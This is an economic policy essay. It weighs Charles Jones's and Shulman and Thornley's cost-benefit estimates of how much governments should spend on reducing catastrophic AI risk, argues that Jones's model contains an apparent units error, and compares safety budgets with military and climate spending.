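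The comparison is weaker than it seems, because nobody chose 4% by weighing costs against benefits. Jones says there is little reason to think it was the right amount. The pandemic was also short, while the AI spending he considers would continue for years. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he assumed a death rate of 0.44% and found that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid. That suggests 4% was too little, although 28% is what people would pay to eliminate the danger entirely, which no AI safety programme can guarantee.

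Covid measures and AI safety also benefit different people. Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone. What Americans gave up to avoid Covid is therefore weak evidence of what they would give up to protect the whole world from AI.

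### The spending rule

Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety. More spending on safety leaves less to enjoy now but raises the chance of being alive to enjoy the future. The best amount is the one at which giving up another dollar of consumption would hurt exactly as much as the extra safety would help. Jones rearranges this condition into a rule:

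s ÷ (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of life relative to yearly consumption)

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending as a proportion of consumption. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls from its current level when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks an elasticity of at least 0.01 is plausible. He takes the risk to be 1%. For the value of life, he divides the usual $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, which gives about 180.

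Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Jones treats this as a lower bound because he tried to choose low values. But the elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, and the result is proportional to it, so a value of 0.001 would give 0.18%.

He uses a simpler version in talks. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. This is the most worth paying, since it assumes the money removes the entire risk. On a slide for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones concedes that this version leaves out how effective the spending would be.

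### The baseline case

For a fuller answer, Jones needs a formula for how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the share of GDP spent on safety, and α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. Spending can never bring the risk below (1 − φ)δ₀, and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

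In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives in ten years, so spending a tenth of GDP each year adds up to a year's GDP. The removable risk therefore halves each time x, the share of GDP spent each year, rises by 0.1, which makes α = 10 × ln 2 = 6.93.

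Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. At that level, e^(−6.93 × 0.158) is about 0.33, so the spending removes about two-thirds of the removable risk. The remaining risk is 0.67%, made up of 0.5% that money can't remove and 0.17% that more spending could.

Jones stops there because any further spending would make people worse off. He lowers the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 122, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because Jones counts future benefits slightly less than present ones. By his formula, the first dollar of safety spending then brings benefits worth 6.93 × 0.5% × 122, or about $4.20. Once two-thirds of the removable risk has gone, another dollar brings only about $1.40. By then people are living on 15.8% less, and Jones assumes that each dollar they give up matters about 1.4 times as much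 to them as before, so the cost of another dollar equals its benefit.

### How the answer changes

Jones varies one assumption at a time and gets these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
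| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is five years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the baseline because less money is needed. The best budget is also smaller if that spending would remove only 20%, because much of the money would be wasted.

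The last row adds a future population the same size as today's. Jones values each future person at twice as much as a living one, since a newborn has a whole life ahead and the average American is about 40. This triples what the country would lose in a catastrophe and nearly doubles the best budget, to 15.8% of GDP. Counting thousands of later generations as well would raise the figure further, but it is already more than any AI safety advocate is likely to ask for.

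Jones then ran 10 million simulations, randomly drawing the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7% of GDP and reduced the share of runs with zero spending to 12.8%.

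The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose and on his assumption that every value within them was equally likely, so it isn't the probability that spending 1% of GDP is a good idea. He had no data on whether, say, money could remove 90% of the risk as easily as 10%. The simulations do show that his conclusion doesn't depend on one particular combination of guesses.

### When the formula gives zero

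Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test for this is the product of three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing.

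In the baseline case, the test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, people would pay only a tenth as much to remove it, so the result falls to 0.3 and the best budget is zero. Dividing either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending by five also brings the result below 1. A best budget of zero can therefore mean either that AI is fairly safe or that it is very dangerous and spending can't reduce the risk.

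The answer is exactly zero rather than small because Jones chose a formula in which the first dollar is only slightly more useful than the millionth. In practice, the first few research projects might be far more valuable than later ones, and a country could then have good reason to fund only those.

### An apparent error of units

Jones's percentages look wrong when converted into dollars. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the programme would cost four times as much as it was worth. If the calculation uses annual consumption per person, $56,000, instead of GDP per person, the cost is still well over twice the benefit.

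The likely cause is that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending when he compares the cost with the value of a life. Solving his equation with this mismatch reproduces his published answers for dangers five, ten and twenty years away, so the problem is in the calculation and not just in how he describes it. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same numbers, and the abstract of the later book chapter repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified.

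If the sacrifice also lasts ten years, the first dollar in the baseline case buys 42 cents' worth of safety instead of $4.20. The best budget is then zero, as it probably would be in most of the 10 million simulations. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the risk would have to be above about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile.

The same correction turns the 1.8% lower bound into 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion, a year for ten years. The bound stays above zero because the simple rule assumes an elasticity of 0.01 at any budget, while in the full model the elasticity is below 0.01 when spending is this small. The $100,000 argument needs no correction because Jones spreads that sum over twenty years before comparing it with a year's GDP.

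### How large the risk is

With the units corrected, the answer depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk a government believes.

Jones relies on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. Because these questions weren't limited to extinction or to the next ten years, a researcher could answer 5% and still think that the chance of everyone dying by 2035 was well below 1%.

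Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the AI experts who took part. The two groups discussed their reasons for months but hardly moved closer together. Both this tournament and Grace's survey predate the break-ins of 2026, so the same people might give different answers now.

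Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that people tend to exaggerate very small probabilities, and that vivid examples or the framing of a question can influence their answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who objected that many of the survey's questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These are reasons to distrust the exact 5%, but they don't show that the true figure is close to zero.

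The table applies Jones's formula to each estimate and keeps his other baseline assumptions. It treats each risk as if it fell within ten years, so the results for the surveys are too high.

| Risk without safety spending | Whose estimate | Best spending by Jones's formula | With the units corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Jones's low-risk example | 0 | 0 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 5.3% of GDP | 0 |
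| 1% | Jones's baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| 3% | AI experts in the tournament | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5% | AI researchers, lower median | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | AI researchers, higher median | 40% | 15.8% |

A government that can't tell which estimate of the risk is right should use their average, weighted by how much it trusts each one, because the benefit of spending in Jones's model is proportional to the risk. If it gives equal weight to 0.38% and 5%, the average is about 2.7%, and the corrected formula recommends spending about 1.4% of GDP. The higher estimate matters more because ignoring a real danger would do the country far more harm than spending money on one that turned out not to exist.

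Each simulation calculates the best budget as if the government knew the true risk and how well spending would work. A real government has to set one budget before it knows either, so the runs where the best budget was zero are not a strong argument for doing nothing.

Lashkari suggests that a government might prefer to prepare for the worst plausible case when it can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. Whether this justifies spending more depends on what the worst case includes. If AI is very dangerous and safety research is useless, the money would achieve nothing. He also points out that governments will learn more as AI develops, while Jones has them choose one level of spending and keep to it. A government could start with a smaller programme and expand it if the evidence became more worrying.

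### How well the money would work

In 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers explained Jones's argument in his newsletter, Platypus Economics, by comparing AI safety with airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which prevent roughly 5,000 deaths. That is $1.2 million per death prevented, a bargain if a life is valued at $10 million. Wolfers discloses that Jones, a friend, is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, but wrote the research before he moved there.

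Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but no measurements support this. The effect of airbags is much easier to measure, because cars crash every day and investigators can compare deaths in cars with and without them. They can't make a similar comparison for human extinction. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model lie less often, as Chen and colleagues did, but nobody has a way to calculate how much that lowers the chance of catastrophe.

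Jones's baseline formula may well underestimate how much the first dollars spent would reduce the risk. In his later talks, Jones says it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP. Over ten years, that would come to $1 trillion, or nearly $3,000 for each of 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance that all of them die by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. Under the baseline formula, $1 trillion would lower the risk only to about 0.99%, too little to justify the cost.

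No evidence can show whether spending $1 trillion would bring the risk down to 0.99%, 0.97% or 0.5%. I find 0.97% quite plausible, since $100 billion a year is about 50 times what donors are expected to give in 2026, and some of the extra work should help. But this is a judgement about research, and economists are no better placed than anyone else to make it. A sceptic who thinks that safety research mostly helps companies build stronger models faster could reasonably expect the spending to increase the risk.

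### Whether extinction costs more than the deaths

Jones values human extinction by adding up the value of everyone's life, using a figure based on people's choices about small risks to themselves. The main difficulty is that everyone would die at once, and nobody's choice of job shows how much worse that would be than the same number of separate deaths. The size of the risk is less of a problem in his baseline case, because 1% over ten years averages 1 in 1,000 a year, about an American logger's risk of being killed at work.

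Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments spend to protect the Earth from asteroids. In 2022, NASA showed that it could push a harmless asteroid off its path. Chevalier generously estimates the cost of America's programme at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the danger, which would lower the chance of an asteroid killing the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That would avert some 4,000 expected deaths for about $0.75 million each. Jones's figure, after allowing for the delay before the danger arrives, is $7.5 million.

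If people valued their lives at a tenth of Jones's figure when threatened with extinction, his baseline formula would recommend no spending even without the correction to its units. But the asteroid budget is poor evidence of what people want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans thought watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. Few of them could have known what the monitoring cost or how likely a collision was. Congress may have neglected asteroids, as Jones thinks it neglects AI.

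Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. Her evidence is more worrying as a forecast of what governments will spend, because they spent little on asteroid defence even though the public supported the programme and the technology worked. AI safety has neither a proven technology nor an agreed estimate of the danger, and a government that takes it seriously may have to slow a profitable industry.

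### Whether anyone could spend so much

At $500,000 per researcher, 1% of US GDP would employ about 620,000 people. The 2025 headcount found about 600 people in technical safety research, and even if it missed half the field, the field would have to grow roughly 500-fold. Fewer people would be needed if each had far more computing, but at $2 million each the money would still pay for 155,000. PierreChuzeville estimates that strict AI safety could use $0.92 billion in 2028, which is less than 1% of even the $100 billion that Jones prefers in his talks.

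In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones asked what $100 billion would buy and answered, "Clearly, I don't know." He suggested more computing power for safety research and more work on narrow AI, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins, which could help medicine without the dangers of a general intelligence. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, adds lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties on AI. Treaties could be very valuable, but diplomats' salaries would use only a small part of the $100 billion.

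Jones is more confident that the world spends too little than he is about the right amount. In the San Francisco talk he guessed that all companies and other organisations together spent perhaps $1 billion a year, which would make $100 billion a hundredfold increase. DT Next cites an estimate of little more than $100 million for 2024. Donors alone may give $1.9 billion in 2026, so the gap has narrowed but is still very large. In the interview with Gilson, Jones said that he couldn't name the exact figure, only that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The error of units weakens that claim less than it weakens his percentages, because even $10 billion a year would be several times what donors give, and would have to lower the risk by only 0.003 percentage points over ten years to be worth its cost.

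The 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid was mostly income they gave up by staying at home. A country could likewise spend a budget of this size on AI safety by developing AI more slowly and accepting less economic growth for a while. This wouldn't require 620,000 researchers, and in Gan's model extra time lowers the risk much more than extra research does. Lashkari observes that most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast AI develops, though Jones's model treats safety spending as separate from AI development.

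The spending model leaves out the benefits people would lose if better AI were delayed. Jones examined those benefits in an earlier paper, which he described in the San Francisco talk. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. If each 10% rise in income always improves people's lives by the same amount, they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. This result surprised Jones, who said he would never take such a risk. If each 10% rise matters less as people get richer, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or below. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%, because people would then be risking their lives to live longer rather than to have more possessions.

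A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, uses the earlier paper to test a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less dangerous. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% or lowers it by around 0.4%, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value and how much the future counts. The author warns against taking the numbers literally, and later found an error in a related calculation of the best length for a pause.

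By May 2026, Jones had another argument for acting early. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* compares the economy to a chain in which the tasks AI still can't do hold back the rest. Unlimited free software, for example, would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. The large benefits of AI should therefore arrive slowly. But someone who wants to attack a computer network or release a virus doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up. If so, a delay in the next few years would sacrifice less growth than his earlier paper implies, though patients waiting for a particular drug could still lose a great deal.

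## Shulman and Thornley's estimate for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley list measures that a government could buy and check whether they are worth the price, whereas Jones works out what share of its income a country should spend on safety. They conclude that the United States should spend up to $400 billion over ten years, at most $10 billion of it on AI, to make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters less likely. On their figures, the programme would save American lives for about $2.2 million each, compared with the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life of about $7 million.

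The chapter appeared in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, but many of its prices are several years older. The 2024 working paper lists Thornley at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving.

### The risk over ten years

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Nothing like that has ever happened, so they rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. He gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives in that time by a 20% chance that it then leads to disaster.

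If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. In a world of 9 billion people, an event that killed 5 billion would kill five people in nine. An American's risk of dying this way in the next ten years is therefore 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

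Ord's figures for AI and pandemics don't quite fit this definition, because they cover events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. An AI system that took permanent control but left most people alive would count, so his 10% figure for AI may overstate the risk of mass death. His pandemic figure may understate it, because a disease could kill 5 billion people without permanently ending civilisation.

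### What the programme would buy

| Danger | Risk over a century | Main measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | Prototype vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories, early detection | $299.6 billion |
| Nuclear war | 5% | Arms-control treaties, inspections, taking missiles off high alert | Up to $10 billion |
| AI | 10% | Research on alignment, interpretability and governance | Up to $10 billion |

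Two items make up most of the cost. One is the Biden administration's 2023 request for pandemic preparedness, $88.2 billion over five years, which Shulman and Thornley double to cover ten. The other is a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new biological threats, at $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention adds $0.8 billion. The total is $319.6 billion, and Shulman and Thornley allow for up to $400 billion.

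AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk but only 3% of the itemised cost. Shulman and Thornley don't explain how they arrived at the $10 billion figure for AI. It would have been a large increase when they wrote, because they put world spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. Donors alone may give $1.9 billion in 2026, almost twice the programme's yearly sum for AI.

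### The cost per life

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. Each American's risk of death would fall by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that would avert 181,500 expected deaths. Dividing $400 billion by 181,500 gives $2.2 million per life.

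Shulman and Thornley value a statistical life at $7 million, which makes 181,500 lives worth $1.27 trillion. The US Department of Transportation's main value was $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The department has since raised its main value to $14.2 million for 2025.

They then discount this sum, because agencies value future benefits less than present ones. They assume that the government spends all the money at the start of the decade and saves all the lives at the end, and they use a high discount rate of 7% a year. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07¹⁰ (about 1.97) gives $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. The same adjustment raises the cost per life from $2.2 million to about $4.3 million.

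| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| As above, but counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, $100,000 per healthy year of life, 7% | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, $50,000 per healthy year of life, 7% | $206 billion | $0.50 |
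| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $7 million a life, 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% | $8 trillion | $20 |

The programme fails if a healthy year is valued at $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite for medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley reply that the figure dates from the 1990s and that inflation and economic growth since then would more than double it. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the fall in risk than 0.1.

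### Whether each part is worth its price

Ord questioned the calculation in the comments on a 2023 version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He pointed out that a government can buy some measures without the others, and that if the whole package only just passes a cost-benefit test, its weaker parts probably fail. Thornley replied that the package only just passes because he and Shulman chose such cautious assumptions, and that each measure might pass under more reasonable assumptions.

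AI safety passes this test most easily. On the cautious assumptions, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 650,000, so $10 billion has to lower it by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the AI measures would need to remove less than 0.2% of that risk. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade. On that estimate, the measures would need to remove about 3% of the risk. They would cost each American about $3 a year.

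The pandemic measures cost 30 times as much, and to justify that they would have to remove about 15% of the risk that Ord estimates. But there is also a case for them that doesn't depend on his estimate. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion by one calculation, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion a year the measures cost. AI has no comparable history, so the case for spending $10 billion on it has to depend on forecasts.

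### Leaving out future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often defend such spending differently. They argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from living, that most of those people would have had good lives, and that a world with more good lives is better. If so, avoiding extinction would matter far more than almost anything else a government does.

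Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much spending. If 10 trillion people could live in the future and a government valued each of them at $7 million, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $70 trillion, more than twice the annual GDP of the United States. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) supports the point mathematically by showing that, on some but not all ways of valuing populations, the sacrifice worth making to avoid an existential catastrophe grows without limit as populations get larger.

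A government that followed the argument based on future people might pay scientists large salaries to give up research that carries even a tiny risk. It might also cut Social Security and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't depend on counting future people, because about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

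Ord thinks Shulman and Thornley are attacking a position nobody seriously holds. Many moral views give weight to future generations but still limit what a government may demand of anyone. He also argues that politicians may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, and gives the ending of slavery as an example. Thornley accepts that many arguments for protecting the future don't lead to extreme sacrifices. But he replies that a government can't use them to work out how much safety it should expect for $1 billion, as it can with cost-benefit analysis. That is a good reason to use cost-benefit analysis to set the budget, though Ord is probably right that it won't win many votes, since it bores or repels much of the public.

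Shulman and Thornley also disagree with Ord about how much protection a government would give up by ignoring future people. They think it would give up little, because the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones add less. If one measure halves a 1% risk, a second that halves the remaining risk removes only a quarter of a percentage point. Ord expects governments to fund much less than the full programme, especially outside the United States. Britain has fewer people and puts a lower value on each life, about £2 million by his estimate. On the cautious assumptions, Britain's benefit would be roughly $50 billion, an eighth of the programme's cost, so it would need other countries to contribute.

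### Five dollars a year for the distant future

Refuges are large, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. The ordinary test justifies spending almost nothing on them, because they would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund them up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

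There is a precedent for counting such payments. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. These answers don't show what people would pay, although $5 a year is a small amount. That sum would still give refuges more money than the programme gives AI safety, which is an odd priority for anyone who thinks AI is the largest danger.

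### Guessed probabilities

Agencies mostly apply these values to dangers they can measure, such as road accidents. Nobody can check Ord's 10% in the same way, and expert forecasts vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament to derive two estimates of the danger from biological catastrophes. The estimate based on specialists' forecasts is 18 times the one based on superforecasters'.

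Ord warned that officials dislike basing large budgets on speculative numbers. Thornley replied that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but people who choose to study extinction may be more worried about it than others, in which case their guesses are biased.

The $646 billion depends only on the 0.1-point fall in risk, not on the 17%. The starting risk matters because it limits how far the risk can fall. If the true risk were 0.2% per decade, the programme would have to remove half of it, which is much harder to believe than removing about a twentieth of 1.85%.

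The change in each person's risk is also fairly ordinary. A fall of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 1 in 18,000 a year, and studies of willingness to pay often use changes of around 1 in 10,000. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, argues that a life doesn't lose value because the chance of losing it is small. But most regulations don't deal with billions of deaths at once. Shulman and Thornley suggest that such deaths may deserve a higher value, because British and American officials have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths, which tend to be more unpleasant than fatal accidents.

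Their claim that governments already accept the method has been weaker since January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean air rules prevent, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports. The agency said that its earlier valuations were too uncertain. The change covers only fine particles and ozone, according to GBH (2026), but W. Kip Viscusi, who helped to develop the method, told Carrier Management (2026) that it would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation. The current administration is therefore unlikely to accept a money value for deaths from AI. But leaving out a benefit because it is uncertain amounts to valuing it at zero, which is probably less accurate than an uncertain estimate.

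Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. But most of this programme is public spending, so even a sympathetic administration would need Congress to fund it, and Congress can refuse even if the programme passes a cost-benefit test.

### Whether spending would lower the risk

Shulman and Thornley give little evidence that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but doesn't show that the programme would achieve it. They admit that a full defence of the figure would need more space.

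Some of the measures depend more on agreement than on money. The United States can't secure a nuclear treaty with Russia if Russia refuses to sign, however much it spends, and Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. They also say that AI safety requires careful deployment and that competition may prevent it, but their list of costs includes nothing for slowing companies down.

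Their preferred figure of a 0.5-point reduction in risk is especially hard to reconcile with the budget. Ord's estimate implies that engineered pandemics contribute only about 0.3 points of risk per decade. Even if the programme eliminated that risk, at least 0.2 points would have to come from reducing the risks of nuclear war and AI, which receive no more than $20 billion between them. The programme could reach 0.5 points only if the risk from pandemics is considerably higher than 3% per century, as Shulman and Thornley suspect, or if a small amount of spending substantially reduces the other two risks.

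On the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.06 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the assumed total, so it could be worthwhile even if it fell well short of 0.5 points. A reduction of 0.06 points seems a reasonable hope, but the programme would not achieve it if the research proved useless or helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

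### A list of measures or a share of income

Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of US GDP, while Jones would justify spending at least 1% on AI alone. Much of the difference comes from the method. Jones calculates a total without specifying what to buy, whereas Shulman and Thornley add up the costs of measures that they could name and price. They would also fund any other measure that passed a cost-benefit test, so their total isn't an upper limit.

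The rule could therefore approve a much larger AI budget. On the cautious assumptions, the $100 billion a year that Jones has mentioned in talks would have to lower the chance of catastrophe over ten years by about 0.15 percentage points to pass. That is five times the 0.03 points needed if a catastrophe would kill everyone, each life is valued at $10 million and the benefit is not discounted. It is also about 15% of the risk Ord attributes to AI over a decade, so a government would need much better evidence for this budget than for $10 billion.

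## Comparison with defence and climate budgets

Governments spent almost $2.9 trillion on their armed forces in 2025. In 2024 governments, companies and households together invested about $2 trillion in limiting climate change and adapting to it. Known spending on AI safety in 2026 is roughly $2.8 billion, about a thousandth of the military total. People who want more money for AI safety often make comparisons like these. The comparisons show that rich countries could afford far more, but they are poor evidence of how much more would be useful, partly because the three totals count very different things.

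### What the military total covers

The military figure, $2,887 billion, comes from SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. It equals 2.5% of world GDP, or $352 per person. The United States spent $954 billion, a third of the total and 3.1% of its GDP. SIPRI includes pay and pensions for the armed forces, weapons, military research and military aid, which it counts as the donor's spending. It excludes veterans' benefits and civil defence. Almost all of the money is public, raised through taxes or borrowed for later taxpayers to repay.

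American defence spending may soon rise steeply. President Trump has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, a 42% increase according to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The White House (2026) splits the request into $1.15 trillion of ordinary annual funding and a separate $350 billion package. The administration wants Congress to pass the package by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

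Congress had approved neither part by late November. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that the House passed a $1.15 trillion defence bill by only four votes. That bill authorises spending but doesn't provide the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that senators want to move part of the $350 billion package into the regular budget. The rest will be harder to pass once Democrats take over both chambers in January.

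The package includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own. That is 4,600 times the current budget of the American centre that tests AI models, and more than nine times the yearly cost of employing 10,000 safety researchers at $500,000 each.

### What the climate total covers

Climate finance is a looser category. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) put it at $2.008 trillion in 2024, with a preliminary estimate of about $2.06 trillion for 2025. Their research group, Climate Policy Initiative, counts new investment, from any source and in any country, that cuts emissions or helps people cope with a warmer climate, plus some spending on policy and training. It excludes the resale of existing assets, as well as guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out.

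The total includes the full cost of each investment, not just the extra cost of choosing a cleaner option. Households spent $111 billion on battery electric cars in 2024, but many of them would have bought a car anyway. For those households, the extra cost was at most the difference in price, and some will save money on fuel.

Private investors and households provided 62% of climate finance in 2023 and 2024. Public bodies provided the other 38%, but more than 60% of public climate finance consists of loans without a large subsidy, so much of it will be repaid. Governments themselves supplied only $140 billion in 2024. Grants, which are not repaid, came to $134 billion, less than 5% of military spending. Taxpayers also bear the cost of tax breaks for solar panels and electric cars, so their full contribution is probably larger than the grants. Even so, a figure near $134 billion is a better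 starting point for comparison with a defence budget than one near $2 trillion.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a similar total in *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026). It expects the world to invest $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2026, compared with $1.2 trillion in oil, gas and coal. The clean energy total covers electricity grids, storage, nuclear power, renewables, efficiency and the switch from fuel to electricity. It overlaps heavily with climate finance, so adding the two would count many projects, such as solar farms, twice.

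Much clean-energy investment at least partly pays for itself. Down To Earth reports an IEA estimate that clean energy, electrification and efficiency let the five largest fuel-importing regions avoid about $260 billion of fossil fuel imports in 2025. An army may prevent a far more expensive war, but it doesn't generate comparable income that could repay a loan.

### Safety spending beside both budgets

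To compare Jones's estimates with these totals, we need a current figure for American GDP. The St Louis Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026) gives an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Before adjustment for inflation, GDP grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*. The rate in the third quarter was 5.6%, according to The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026).

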